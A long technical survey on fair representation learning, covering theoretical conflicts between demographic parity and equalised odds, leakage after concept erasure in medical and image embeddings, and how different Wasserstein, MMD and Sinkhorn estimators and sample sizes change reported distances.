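The bound comes from moving group 0 onto group 1 in two steps. The first step moves people in group 0 within their labels until each label's distribution matches group 1's, which gives the first two terms. Group 0 then differs from group 1 only in its mix of labels, and correcting the mix gives the third term. In the example with base rates of 0.3 and 0.1, D1 and D0 are zero and the bound is exact. In the xor example, the bound is 1 but the true distance is 0, because the differences within the two labels cancel. A small overall distance therefore does not limit the distances within labels.

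### When both kinds of independence can hold

The formula for W1 also shows when Z can be independent of S both overall and within each label. If Z is independent of S within each label, then for any set A,

P(Z ∈ A | S = 0) − P(Z ∈ A | S = 1) = (r0 − r1) × [P(Z ∈ A | Y = 1) − P(Z ∈ A | Y = 0)].

Overall independence makes the left side zero for every A. So either the base rates are equal, or every set A has the same probability under both labels, which means Z is independent of Y.

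He and colleagues prove a version for a single score. If Z is independent of S overall and the base rates differ, any score computed from Z that is independent of S within each label is also independent of Y. A recipient therefore cannot avoid the conflict by choosing the downstream model carefully.

The proof needs Y to have only two values. Suppose a disease can be absent, mild or severe, with shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in group 0 and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in group 1. Let Z be 0 when the disease is absent, 1 when it is severe, and the result of a fair coin flip (0 or 1) when it is mild. Z then equals 1 for half of each group and does not depend on S within any label, although the groups' rates of disease differ and Z is informative about severity. This works because the distribution of Z for mild cases is an equal mixture of its distributions for the other two labels, which is unlikely in real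 data.

### What parity costs in accuracy

Unequal base rates also limit a model's accuracy under demographic parity. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* proves that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least |r0 − r1|. The reason is the same as for the earlier bound on predicting numbers, with base rates replacing the outcome distributions.

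With base rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. For example, a classifier that answers yes to 30% of each group can be perfect in group 0. In group 1 it can find all the diseased people, but it must also flag 22% of the healthy ones. The false-positive rates are then 0 and 0.22, so the classifier satisfies parity but violates equalised odds.

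The bound weights the groups equally, whatever their size. If group 1 is a tenth of the population and all the errors are in that group, overall error is only 2%, which barely reflects the harm to group 1. If the representation is not quite independent of S, the bound drops to |r0 − r1| − TV(P0, P1).

Independence within each label removes this conflict, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds at any base rates. Such independence does not make a classifier accurate, however. Zhao and colleagues combined their two adversaries with a loss that weights errors on both labels equally, and achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier methods on balanced data. On an imbalanced dataset, their method was the only one with equal error rates across groups, but this lowered its accuracy.

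### Embeddings that reveal the attribute once the label is known

Hospitals and companies often edit finished embeddings to remove information about S without using any task label. He and colleagues tested what remains after such an edit, using 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the others, so the base rates differed by 0.77.

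They used LEACE, which equalises the groups' means, to edit embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. They also trained attackers to predict whether an image has a tube. They report AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

After the LEACE edit, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still predict the sensitive attribute among patients with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit. Embeddings from two other encoders gave 0.671 and 0.648. Two common audits did not detect this leakage. A linear probe on the data used for the edit scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. On new patients, an attacker who saw only the embeddings scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

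Part of this leakage is unrelated to labels, because a nonlinear attacker can use group differences that LEACE does not remove. He and colleagues separated the two effects by fitting LEACE to the same embeddings they released, which removes sampling error, and then using a linear attacker. This attacker reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses. When they instead equalised the means within each diagnosis, a method they call TC-LEACE, it reached 0.502 and 0.483. Ignoring the label therefore causes some leakage, but only a modest amount.

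They repeated the test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with 85 pairs of facial attributes and four encoders. After LEACE, the attackers scored 0.860 to 0.900 within labels. A nonlinear attacker without the label scored 0.863 to 0.903, so access to the label added almost nothing on this dataset. The attributes in most pairs were only weakly associated.

The edit also made the pneumothorax task harder. Suppose a linear score averages d higher for images with a pneumothorax than for those without, whether or not there is a tube. If the tube and no-tube groups must have the same overall mean, then at the same diagnosis, images with a tube must score 0.77d lower on average than images without one. The results followed this pattern. A linear model's AUROC for telling treated pneumothoraces from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614, while its AUROC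 for untreated ones fell from 0.886 to 0.808. Its overall AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731 with LEACE but only to 0.865 with TC-LEACE, and leakage within diagnoses was about the same for both methods. A nonlinear model lost far less, falling from 0.918 to 0.897 with LEACE.

Another method, which subtracts from each embedding the part that a regression attributes to the tube, increased the leakage. It raised a nonlinear attacker's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited embeddings. This can happen when base rates differ between groups. Suppose Z is 0 for healthy people and 5 for diseased people in both groups, and the base rates are 0.3 in group 0 and 0.1 in group 1. The group means are 1.5 and 0.5, so the method shifts group 0 down by 1 relative to group 1. The overall means now match, but diseased people have the value 4 in group 0 and 5 in group 1, so Z reveals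 which group they belong to.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found leakage within labels on four other datasets. They kept only edits after which a linear probe for the attribute scored below 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score is the probe's parity gap, or twice its balanced accuracy minus 1. They then fitted a separate linear probe for each task label, and also a nonlinear probe that did not use the label. For LEACE the results were:

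| Data and task | Attribute | Linear probes within labels, before | Linear probes within labels, after | Nonlinear probe without label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs: land or water bird | Background | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Biographies: surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tweets: mentions another user or not | Dialect | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Online comments: toxic or not | Whether a comment refers to gender or sexual orientation | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

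For the biographies, a linear probe given the profession still identified gender with about 98% balanced accuracy. Gender and profession matched the dominant pairing in 88% of these biographies, so the two forms of independence conflict strongly in this data.

Pont and Garth's own method reshapes the embeddings before the edit so that the task and the attribute rely less on the same directions. Combined with LEACE, it lowered leakage within labels to 0.61 for the birds, 0.30 for the tweets and 0.10 for the comments, but left it at 0.96 for the biographies. It also raised accuracy for the combination of label and attribute with the lowest accuracy, most notably for the birds, from 14% to 74%.

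None of these edits made Z independent of S overall, so the experiments do not reproduce the xor example. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) came closer in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to make Z independent of S while a decoder, which also receives S, reconstructs the original embedding. On tweets labelled by sentiment, with dialect as a proxy for race, a classifier reached a small parity gap (about 0.03 at 69% accuracy), and the typical gap in true-positive rates was also small (about 0.04 at about 70% accuracy).

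Their theory suggests when to expect this. It assumes that everything in the embedding other than S is independent of S. If the label depends only on the remaining content, the base rates are equal, and a representation that keeps all of that content satisfies both kinds of independence. The assumption fails when the label is associated with S. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

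### A causal argument against fair representations

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, question whether Z should be made independent of S when the aim is good predictions. They divide the information in a medical image into disease features, which the disease causes, and group features, which reflect attributes such as sex. They want a fair representation to be effective, meaning that it removes information about S that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless, meaning that on the test data it is as informative about the label as the full image.

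Jones and Glocker assume that ordinary training keeps exactly the information that helps to predict the label. Any group features it keeps must therefore help to predict the label in the training data, even when the disease features are already known. So a representation can be effective only if group features were useful in training. It can be harmless only if they are useless in the test data, and these conditions cannot both hold if the two datasets have the same distribution. They conclude that fair representation learning is futile when researchers judge it by performance on data like the training data, and they cite several benchmarks in which it brought no consistent improvement.

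The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on what counts as harm. Under their definition, a representation is harmful if it loses any information, however little and whatever the gain in parity. Someone who wants demographic parity for its own sake, for example to limit what an adversarial vendor can do, has already accepted some loss of accuracy. The bound from *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* is more useful to that person because it gives the minimum loss.

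The assumption about ordinary training also fits some encoders better than others. A network trained to detect pneumothorax may discard information that does not help with that task. A general-purpose encoder is not trained for that task, so its embeddings may contain information about sex that is irrelevant to pneumothorax. Removing that information could be harmless even on data like the training data. The assumption also requires unlimited data, but a model trained on a few hundred patients may learn accidental associations with sex that a fair representation would have prevented.

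Jones and Glocker allow that a fair representation can help if the training data contain a bias that will be absent when people use the model. They tested this by adding three kinds of bias to the training data of medical-image datasets and evaluating on unbiased data. The effect depended on how easily a classifier could recognise the group from the image, which ranged from an AUROC of 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. When the group was easy to recognise, fair representations improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group without hurting the other group, but they substantially reduced accuracy for both when the group was hard to recognise.

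### When the labels are biased

Such bias can come from the labels themselves. For example, Jones and Glocker describe software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and works less well in some languages than in others. In another experiment, they relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, trained ordinary disease classifiers and tested them against the correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly on datasets where the AUROC for recognising the group was below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall further as the group became easier to recognise. A model that can recognise the group can learn a separate rule for it, including the mistakes in its labels. Otherwise it has to use one rule for everyone, and the other group's correct labels outweigh the mistakes.

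Label errors affect a within-label distance but not the overall distance, which doesn't use labels. Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women have a disease, and Z follows N(5, 1) in people who have it and N(0, 1) in everyone else. The overall and within-label distances between the sexes are then all zero. If the men's records are correct but a quarter of the diseased women are listed as healthy, 9.7% of the women recorded as healthy have the disease. The W1 distance between men and women recorded as healthy becomes 0.097 × 5 = 0.48, even though Z has the same distribution in men and women with the same true disease status.

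An audit can also make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of missing a real violation. Suppose an encoder reproduces the recorded diagnosis, so that Z is 1 for people recorded as diseased and 0 for everyone else. Within each recorded label, men and women have the same value of Z, so both distances are zero and an audit of equalised odds detects no violation. But a model that outputs Z detects every diseased man and only three quarters of the diseased women. The overall W1 distance is 0.3 − 0.225 = 0.075, which an auditor who trusts the records would attribute to a real difference in base rates.

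## How the choice of estimator changes the number

Researchers who report a "Wasserstein distance" between two sets of vectors often compute different quantities. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) uses an optimal transport cost with a smoothing term. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) averages the distances computed separately for each coordinate. *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (Rodríguez-Vítores, Lalanne and Loubes, 2025) averages the distances along different directions in space. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* trains a neural network to estimate W1.

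Two examples with Gaussian groups show how much the results can differ. In the correlation example, Z has two coordinates with variance 1 in both groups, and their correlation is 0.9 among men and −0.9 among women. The rule "yes if the coordinates have the same sign" accepts 86% of men and 14% of women. In the shift example, Z has 1,024 independent coordinates with variance 1, and the groups differ only in their means, which are 0.5 apart. The largest possible parity gap is 0.197, as in the running example.

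| Quantity | Correlation example | Shift example |
|---|---|---|
| W2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Best linear critic | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sliced W2 | 0.71 | 0.016 |
| Average W1 over coordinates | 0 | 0.0005 to 0.016 |
| Gaussian-kernel MMD, width 1 | 0.41 | below 10^−100 |
| Square root of the Sinkhorn divergence, ε = 1 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

These values are for whole populations, so the differences between them don't come from sampling error. The W2 of 1.50 comes from the Gaussian formula. Along one diagonal, the standard deviation is 1.38 for men and 0.32 for women, and along the other these are reversed, so W2 = √(2 × 1.06²).

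### Exact matching

The most direct method treats the two samples as if they were the populations. It computes the distance from every man's vector to every woman's and finds the optimal transport plan by linear programming.

If the groups differ in size, the transport plan splits people's weight. Suppose two men have the values 0 and 3, and three women have the values 1, 2 and 6. Each man has a weight of 1/2 and each woman a weight of 1/3. The man at 0 sends 1/3 to the woman at 1 and 1/6 to the woman at 2. The man at 3 sends 1/6 to the woman at 2 and 1/3 to the woman at 6. Multiplying each weight by the distance it moves and adding the results gives W1 = 1.83. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues give the general formula for these weights when Z is a single number.

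With n people in each group, the running time grows like n³ log n, according to *A User's Guide to Sampling Strategies for Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025). Doubling the sample therefore makes the running time more than eight times as long. With 10,000 people per group, there are 100 million pairwise distances to compute.

Exact matching has no settings to tune, so two auditors with the same data and scaling get the same number. On average, that number is higher than the distance between the populations, because two samples always differ by chance. Averaging over small batches raises it further. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) studies corrections that use a second sample from one of the groups. One correction subtracts the W2 distance between that group's two samples from the W2 distance between the groups. On average, the result never exceeds the true W2, so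 it is biased in the opposite direction from exact matching.

### A neural critic

Researchers can also estimate W1 from its dual form, as Feng and colleagues did, by training a critic to maximise the difference in its mean output between groups, under a limit on its slope. The difference at the end of training is the estimate.

A critic that is too simple or undertrained misses the best function and gives too low a value. For example, a linear critic like the one Feng and colleagues used would return 0 in the correlation example, where the group means are equal. An error in the slope limit can make the value too high or too low. If the steepest slope allowed is K instead of 1, the largest possible difference is K × W1.

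One way to limit the slope is to clamp every weight of the network to a small range after each training step. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* clamps weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 and tunes this limit as a hyperparameter. It also tried newer ways of limiting the slope, but they all performed worse. Clamping is reasonable for training a classifier, but the resulting number is not W1. With a linear critic, the estimate is 0.01 times the sum of the absolute differences in coordinate means. In the shift example, that is 0.005 if the whole shift lies along one coordinate and 0.16 if it is spread evenly over all 1,024. The true distance is 0.5 in both cases. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) also found that, in deeper networks, clamped critics learn very simple functions and ignore features of the distribution such as its spread.

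That paper instead proposed a gradient penalty, which adds λ(slope − 1)² to the training loss, where the slope is the critic's, measured at random points on lines between members of the two groups. The default λ is 10. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) points out that this does not necessarily estimate W1. The theory behind the penalty applies to pairs from the optimal transport plan, but training uses random pairs. The theory also assumes that the best critic is differentiable.

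A trained critic can greatly underestimate W1. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, compared two fixed sets of 10,000 photographs and computed the exact W1 between them, which was 41.21. They then trained critics with a gradient penalty for 300,000 steps under many settings and divided each estimate by the critic's steepest observed slope. The resulting estimates were about a tenth of the true value. In a two-dimensional example with eight clusters, the true distance was 6.92 times the critic's value at the end of training.

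An auditor should not assume that a critic on embeddings is accurate, even though raw photographs are harder to compare than most embeddings and one of the distributions in the two-dimensional test kept changing while the critic trained. Exact matching on a few thousand people can check the critic's accuracy directly. Stanczuk and colleagues also tested a method that replaces the slope limit with a second function, computed from the critic and the distances between points. Its estimates closely matched the exact distance between batches.

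### Random directions

The sliced distance projects every vector onto a random direction, which reduces it to a single number. W2 between two sets of single numbers requires only sorting. The method computes W2² between the two projected groups, repeats this for many directions, averages the results and takes the square root.

The sliced distance is zero only if the groups have the same distribution, because a distribution's projections in all directions determine it completely. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) uses this fact to prove that the sliced distance is a true distance. Its scale, however, depends on d, the number of coordinates. If a vector has length m, its squared projection onto a random direction averages m²/d. Applying this to each person's move under the best transport plan gives

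sliced W2 ≤ W2/√d.

In d dimensions, sliced W2 is at most W2/√d. A pure shift reaches this bound because every projection of the groups is also a shift, so a shift of length m gives a sliced W2 of m/√d. A shift of 0.5 gives 0.5 in one dimension, 0.05 in 100 and 0.016 in 1,024, while the largest parity gap stays at 0.197. Comparing encoders by sliced distance therefore favours those with more output dimensions.

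Multiplying the sliced distance by √d removes this effect for shifts. The result never exceeds W2, but it can still be too low. In the correlation example it is 1.01 instead of 1.50, because each projection uses its own optimal transport plan and no single plan is optimal in every direction.

Sliced W1 also gives an upper bound on W1, but the bound is weak in high dimensions. For groups that lie in a bounded region, *A Novel Sliced Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2025) states that W1 is at most a constant times the sliced W1 raised to the power 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of coordinates. With 100 coordinates, a sliced W1 of 0.01 raised to that power is 0.955, so the bound barely limits W1.

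The sliced distance is much faster to compute than exact matching. *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho, 2024) reports that the time needed to compute a barycentre grows like n³ log n with linear programming, n² with smoothing and n log n with slicing, and describes n² as too slow for a hundred thousand points or more. (Its "marginal fairness" means that the barycentre is equally far from every distribution, and is unrelated to how a model treats people.) When there are many coordinates, the projections take most of the time needed to compute the sliced distance itself. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that projection time grows like the number of directions times the number of coordinates times n.

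Using a finite number of directions adds random error. *A User's Guide to Sampling Strategies for Sliced Optimal Transport* says this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of directions. For a shift in many dimensions, the typical error is about 10% of the sliced distance with 50 directions and 2% with 1,000.

### One coordinate at a time

Alloula and colleagues wanted to predict when rebalancing the training data changes a model's performance for a subgroup. They compared the embeddings of subgroups among people with the same label, using a pretrained model (1,024 coordinates in one case). To get their Wasserstein distance, they computed the W1 distance between the subgroups on each coordinate and averaged over the coordinates.

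Averaging the W1 distances of the individual coordinates is fast, and the average never exceeds the W1 distance between the full representations, but it ignores how the coordinates vary together. In the correlation example, each coordinate follows N(0, 1) in both groups, so the average is 0. If we rotate Z by 45 degrees, the coordinates line up with the two diagonals and the average becomes 0.85, although every achievable parity gap stays the same. In the shift example, the average is 0.5/1,024 = 0.0005 if the shift lies along one coordinate and 0.016 if it is spread evenly over all of them.

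Alloula and colleagues accurately describe the measure as comparing each coordinate's distribution. They also compute a total variation distance averaged over coordinates, which likewise misses differences in how coordinates vary together, and a Fréchet distance that uses all the covariances. On chest X-rays, the three measures were correlated across subgroups. This is some evidence that the choice matters little for ranking subgroups within one model, but the values are on different scales.

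### Gaussian-kernel MMD

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, avoids transport altogether. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how close two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2h²)),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width h sets how quickly it falls. If Z0 and Z0′ are two independent people from group 0, and Z1 and Z1′ two from group 1, then

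MMD² = E k(Z0, Z0′) + E k(Z1, Z1′) − 2 E k(Z0, Z1).

MMD is positive when people are, on average, closer to members of their own group than to members of the other.

To estimate MMD² from n men x1, …, xn and m women y1, …, ym, we replace each expectation by an average over pairs:

1/(n(n − 1)) Σ k(xi, xj) + 1/(m(m − 1)) Σ k(yi, yj) − 2/(nm) Σ k(xi, yj),

where the first two sums run over pairs of different people. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is the true MMD². A biased version also pairs each person with themselves, which adds a score of 1 each time and raises the result. With small samples the two can disagree badly. For the three men with values 0, 1 and 3 and the three women with values 1, 2 and 6, a width of 1 gives −0.24 with the unbiased estimator and 0.28 with the biased one. An unbiased estimate of a quantity near zero has to be negative some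 of the time, so a report that gives only the square root has to explain what happened to the negative values.

The width determines which differences MMD can detect. The table gives the population MMD for three pairs of groups.

| Groups | Total variation | h = 0.01 | h = 0.1 | h = 1 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1) | 0.197 | 0.029 | 0.092 | 0.217 | 0.049 |
| N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) | 0.323 | 0.041 | 0.129 | 0.307 | 0.024 |
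| Everyone at 0 and everyone at 0.01 | 1 | 0.887 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The gap between 0 and 0.01 affects MMD with a narrow kernel but has almost no effect with a wide one. The pair that differs in spread has a higher MMD than the pair that differs in mean at a kernel width of 1, but a lower MMD at a width of 10. This happens because a very wide kernel is nearly a quadratic function of distance, so h × MMD approaches the difference in means as the width h grows.

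A suitable width also depends on the number of coordinates. In the shift example, two people in the same group are typically about 45 apart. With a width of 1, the kernel is practically 0 for any two people, so MMD is practically 0 for almost any difference between the groups. If we set the width to 45, MMD is 0.009, which is small but measurable with a very large sample.

### The Sinkhorn divergence, between transport and MMD

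Exact matching is slow because it looks for the single cheapest plan. Entropic regularisation makes the problem easier by adding a cost for plans that differ from random pairing:

OT_ε(P0, P1) = min { E C(Z0, Z1) + ε KL },

where the minimum runs over all couplings. C is the cost of a move, usually the distance or the squared distance, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coupling and one that pairs people independently. When ε is small, the plan stays close to the cheapest one. When ε is large, each man's weight spreads over nearly all the women.

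The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the best plan by rescaling it repeatedly, first so that each man sends out exactly his share, then so that each woman receives exactly hers, until the changes are negligible. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, found that 10 or 20 rounds are enough for points in a unit square when C is the distance and ε is at least 0.05. Smaller values of ε generally need more rounds.

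The regularised cost is always at least as high as the exact one, and it is above zero even when the groups are identical. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting each group's cost against itself:

S_ε(P0, P1) = OT_ε(P0, P1) − ½ OT_ε(P0, P0) − ½ OT_ε(P1, P1).

Feydy and colleagues prove that, when the cost is the distance or the squared distance on a bounded region, S_ε is never negative and is zero only when the groups have the same distribution. The table shows both quantities for normal distributions, with squared distance as the cost.

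| ε | OT_ε, both groups N(0, 1) | S_ε, N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1) | S_ε, N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact W2²) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Researchers use the name "Sinkhorn distance" for the regularised cost without the correction, which is shown in the second column. With ε = 1, this cost is 0.91 between two identical groups, which is higher than the true W2² of 0.25 between the two different groups in the running example.

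The last column shows the transition from transport to MMD. As ε falls to 0, S_ε approaches the exact transport cost. As ε grows, Feydy and colleagues show that S_ε approaches half the squared MMD with kernel −C. With squared distance as the cost, this limit is the squared difference in means, so S_ε at large ε barely reflects differences in spread. With plain distance as the cost, the limit still detects every kind of difference, but its scale changes. In the running example with this cost, S_ε falls from 0.5, which is W1, to 0.07.

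ε is measured in the same units as the cost. If we multiply Z by 10 and the cost is squared distance, ε has to grow by a factor of 100 to smooth the plan as much as before. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* uses plain distance and ε = 0.01 on embeddings of handwritten digits. That is very little smoothing if two embeddings are typically 10 apart, but a lot if they are 0.01 apart.

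In the benchmarks of Feydy and colleagues, a Sinkhorn divergence took 20 to 50 times as long to compute as an MMD. With software that avoids storing all the pairwise distances, they still processed 100,000 points per group in seconds.

### A comparison in training

*ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (2025) describes most fair representation learning as choosing a measure of how much the group distributions differ, then finding a representation that minimises it. In *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020) varied only the measure. They trained a network with one hidden layer on many tasks at once and penalised the difference between men's and women's representations. The penalty was either the squared difference in means, the unbiased estimate of Gaussian-kernel MMD² or the Sinkhorn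 divergence with squared distance.

The data were exam results from 139 London schools, grades of 5,000 students at the University of Genoa, and film ratings from 943 people. To test whether the representation transferred, the researchers left out one task, trained on the rest and froze the hidden layer. They then trained a new output layer on 70% of the data for the missing task and tested it on the other 30%. The table gives the parity gap between men and women on that task, averaged over the possible outputs, with the error rate in brackets. These networks had a sigmoid activation and did not receive gender as an input.

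| Data | No penalty | Means | MMD | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exams | 0.088 (7.7%) | 0.018 (9.9%) | 0.017 (10.1%) | 0.017 (10.2%) |
| University exams | 0.175 (9.1%) | 0.136 (11.7%) | 0.126 (11.9%) | 0.115 (11.6%) |
| Film ratings | 0.128 (7.9%) | 0.012 (10.3%) | 0.009 (10.1%) | 0.008 (9.8%) |

For the school and film data, matching the means achieved nearly all of the reduction. The penalties differed more on the university data, especially when the network also received gender as an input. In that case, the gap was 0.212 without a penalty, 0.200 with matched means, 0.162 with MMD and 0.135 with the Sinkhorn divergence. Matching the means lowered the gap by only 0.012, close to the standard deviation of about 0.01 over 30 runs.

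The paper's theory covers only MMD. It bounds how much the average MMD² on future tasks can exceed the average on the training tasks, and the bound tightens as the number of tasks grows relative to the size of the representation. The proof relies on the MMD² estimator being unbiased. Extending it to the Sinkhorn divergence would require a formula for the bias of the Sinkhorn estimator.

The experiment compares the measures as training penalties and does not test how well they measure dependence on gender. Oneto and colleagues report errors and parity gaps but not the distances that remained after training. They tuned the penalty weight and the representation size but not the kernel width or ε, and other values of these might have changed the ranking.

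### What to state beside the number

Any distance should be reported with its order (W1 or W2), whether it is squared, the layer, the number of coordinates and any rescaling of them, the number of people in each group, and whether the comparison is only between people with the same label. The other settings to report depend on the estimator.

| Estimator | Settings to state |
|---|---|
| Exact matching | Whole sample or batches, batch size, any correction for sampling error |
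| Neural critic | Architecture, training steps, method and value of the slope limit, steepest slope observed, whether the final estimate uses new people |
| Sliced distance | Number of directions, whether the result is multiplied by √d |
| Coordinate average | Average or sum, any rotation of Z beforehand |
| Gaussian-kernel MMD | Kernel width and how the auditor chose it, biased or unbiased estimator |
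| Sinkhorn | Cost function, ε, whether the value includes the KL term, whether the self-costs are subtracted, stopping rule |

An auditor can also calibrate an estimator on the actual data by copying one group's vectors and adding the same vector of length 0.5 to every copy. W1 and W2 between the original and shifted vectors are then both exactly 0.5. If the auditor reports the estimator's value for this pair, readers can convert between scales, at least for shifts.

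## How sample size changes the result

The estimators above were applied to whole populations, but an auditor has only samples, and two samples differ even when they come from the same population. Suppose Z is a single number that follows N(0, 1), and a hospital splits 2,000 men at random into two groups of 1,000. W1 between the groups averages about 0.06. With 60 men in each group, it averages 0.24. Chance differences in either direction raise the estimate because a distance cannot be negative. The noise floor is the average estimated distance between two groups that come from the same distribution.

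A floor of 0.06 is small compared with the running example's distance of 0.5, but when the representation has hundreds of coordinates, the floor can be far larger than any difference worth detecting.

### The noise floor of the Gaussian distance

From here on, d is the number of coordinates of Z, and n0 and n1 are the numbers of people in the two groups. Suppose both groups follow the same Gaussian with identity covariance, meaning that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. On each coordinate, the sample mean has variance 1/n0 in group 0 and 1/n1 in group 1. The difference between the two means averages zero, but its square averages 1/n0 + 1/n1. Over all the coordinates, the first term of the squared Gaussian distance therefore averages

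d(1/n0 + 1/n1).

When two groups have the same mean, the true squared distance between their means is 0, but the distance estimated from samples is larger. With 768 coordinates, a common size for embeddings, and variance 1 in each, the estimate averages 1.5 for 1,000 people per group and 13.6 if one of the groups has only 60. A real shift of 0.5 between the groups, which allows a parity gap of up to 0.197, would add only 0.25.

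The covariance term has a much higher floor. When both groups are much larger than d, this term is close to a quarter of the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two sample covariance matrices. Each squared difference averages 2(1/n0 + 1/n1) on the diagonal and half of that elsewhere. Adding up d diagonal entries and d(d − 1) others gives

d(d + 1)/4 × (1/n0 + 1/n1).

For groups of equal size, the formula stays accurate until the group size falls to about d. The table shows both terms for two samples from the same population with 768 coordinates.

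| People in the two groups | Mean term | Covariance term | Gaussian distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 0.015 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.15 | 30 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1.5 | 295 | 17.2 |
| 1,000 and 60 | 13.6 | about 1,120 | 33.6 |

The best evidence on this bias comes from image generation, where researchers score generators with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the squared Gaussian distance between the vectors that a network computes for real and for generated images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that for Gaussian data, FID's worst-case bias scales as d²/n, while its random error scales only as √(d/n) once n exceeds d. They assume that one of the two distributions is known exactly, but a fairness audit has to estimate both, and both estimates add bias.

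The last row of the table does not follow the formula, which would give about 2,600. Once we subtract their mean, the vectors of 60 people span at most 59 directions, so their sample covariance matrix has zero variance in the other 709. The Gaussian distance counts this missing variance as a real difference between the groups. The covariance term stops growing only because it cannot exceed the total variance of the two groups, 1,536 here.

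Software still returns a number when there are too few samples for the covariance matrices to be invertible, because the formula needs matrix square roots but no inverses. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that most implementations take the square root of a non-symmetric product of the two covariance matrices. It instead uses an eigendecomposition, which always gives a real-valued result but does not correct the bias from small samples.

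### Rates of convergence

Exact matching degrades the most as dimensions are added. If we scatter n points evenly in a d-dimensional cube with side 1, each point's share of the volume is 1/n, the volume of a small cube with side n^(−1/d). A point's nearest neighbour in a second sample is typically about that far away, up to a constant, and no transport plan can move the point a shorter distance than that. As del Barrio and colleagues recount, the distance between two such samples shrinks like n^(−1/d) in three or more dimensions. In one dimension, W1 shrinks like n^(−1/2).

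Halving the sampling error in an estimated Wasserstein distance takes four times as much data in one dimension and about a million times as much (2^20) in 20. In higher dimensions, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of people and d the number of dimensions. Going from 1,000 people to a million in 20 dimensions reduces this factor only from 0.71 to 0.50. Embeddings often lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, and the error then shrinks at the faster rate for that smaller number. Even so, an auditor cannot rely on a larger sample to remove the error.

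With 768 independent coordinates and 1,000 people per group, nearest neighbours are about 36 apart and random pairs about 39. W1 between two samples from the same population must lie between these two distances. A true shift of 0.5 between the groups would raise the distance between random pairs by about 0.003.

The sliced distance avoids this problem because it compares only one-dimensional projections. When Z has identity covariance, its projection onto any direction follows N(0, 1), so the floor is the same for every d. For sliced W2 with 1,000 people per group, the floor is about 0.08. But a shift of a given size produces a smaller sliced distance as d grows. In 768 dimensions, a shift of 0.5 produces a sliced distance of 0.018, and the floor falls to that level only at roughly 20,000 people per group.

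When the two groups have the same distribution, the unbiased estimate of MMD² averages exactly zero. The biased estimate instead averages (1/n0 + 1/n1)(1 − κ), where κ is the average kernel value for two random people. With a narrow kernel in many dimensions, κ is nearly zero, so the biased estimate averages about 1/n0 + 1/n1.

The Sinkhorn divergence falls between MMD and exact matching in its sensitivity to sample size. At a fixed ε, its error shrinks like n^(−1/2), but the constant factor grows like a power of 1/ε, and that power rises with d. When ε is small, the divergence therefore converges slowly, as exact matching does.

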